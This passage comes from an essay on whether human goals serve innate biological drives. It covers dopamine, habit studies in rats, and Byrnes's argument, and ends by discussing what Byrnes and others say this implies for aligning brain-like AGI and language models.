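Conversely, evidence that dopamine teaches the cortex wouldn't be enough to show that it teaches the cortex to serve biological drives. Some dopamine signals in the striatum seem to reflect neutral cues or the animal's own actions rather than reward. If the cortex received similar signals, dopamine could train it to predict events or repeat movements unrelated to hunger or fear.

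Even behaviour that was first learned because of a drive can continue without it. In 1982 Christopher Adams trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then made them dislike the pellets by pairing them with a drug that caused sickness. Rats with little training pressed less afterwards, but rats with a lot of training kept pressing. Attempts to reproduce this effect of extra training in people have had mixed results. The rat experiment still shows that reward can create behaviour that continues when the outcome is no longer attractive.

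Pressing a lever out of habit may not count as a goal, but Byrnes argues more generally that all goals depend on drives, including those that seem to oppose them. He argues that even a hunger striker's wish for freedom comes from innate drives, probably social ones such as those behind pride, though the striker's reason seems to be resisting a biological urge. If we keep asking why the person wants something, we must eventually reach something that simply feels good or bad. Byrnes argues that learning to predict sensory input can't supply that feeling, because we learn from it only how the world is.

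If Byrnes is right, the cortex resists the limbic system in the struggle Urban describes because it is serving other drives. A learner with no preferences would plausibly never acquire any from prediction alone. But this argument is about where goals originally came from, and it doesn't show that each goal still serves the drive that produced it. A person might first campaign for a cause to win a friend's approval, then continue after the friendship ends and everyone they know disapproves. Byrnes's argument is compatible with another drive having taken over, but also with the goal having become valuable in itself through long association with approval.

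The claim that every goal serves a drive also becomes hard to test if we can add a new drive whenever we find a goal that doesn't fit, because no goal could then count against it. Chen and Macosko count compassion, curiosity and social bonding as innate drives, alongside hunger and thirst. They may well be right, but then the claim no longer means what Musk's monkey brain suggests. Giving away your lunch out of compassion would serve a drive, and so would eating it.

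Testing whether a goal depends on a biological drive would require identifying the drive separately from the goal. Asterisk describes work by Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard on circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolated animals seek company. Researchers could teach a mouse one route to its companions and another to food, isolate it, and then silence the circuits that respond to isolation. If the mouse stopped taking the route to its companions but still took the route to food, its social goal would depend on that drive. If it kept visiting its companions for weeks without any other benefit, the goal would have become at least partly independent of the drive. Researchers cannot yet run a comparable test on a person's wish for freedom.

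### The extension to AI

Byrnes developed his account because of what it might imply for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people across a wide range of tasks. In the abstract of *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, he supposes someone builds such a system using principles of learning and cognition similar to the brain's. Its designers would have to choose its drives. Byrnes thinks some form of curiosity may be necessary for intelligence but kindness isn't, and he points to highly capable people who seem to lack some of the usual social instincts. A designer could instead give the system a drive to increase a company's bank balance. He expects non-human drives like this by default, because nobody yet knows how to build the human social ones.

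Marblestone accepts the same condition, writing that Byrnes's model has little relevance to AI safety if large language models can reach general intelligence without a brain-like division into learning and steering.

Chen and Macosko argue that existing language models resemble the brain's learning regions because they improve mainly through larger networks, more data and longer training. Developers usually add human preferences afterwards, by training the model on people's judgements of its answers. Evolution, by contrast, built many opposing drives into the brain. Chen and Macosko suggest that AI may be hard to align with human intentions because it lacks such a rich set of goals.

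Their suggestion also assumes that a richer set of drives makes a learner safer, which their own examples give reason to doubt. Humans have a very rich set, yet processed sugar and addictive drugs exploit it easily. Both this argument and Byrnes's require only that rewards shape what the system pursues, whether or not dopamine acts in the cortex. In an artificial network, the designers decide which connections a reward can change.
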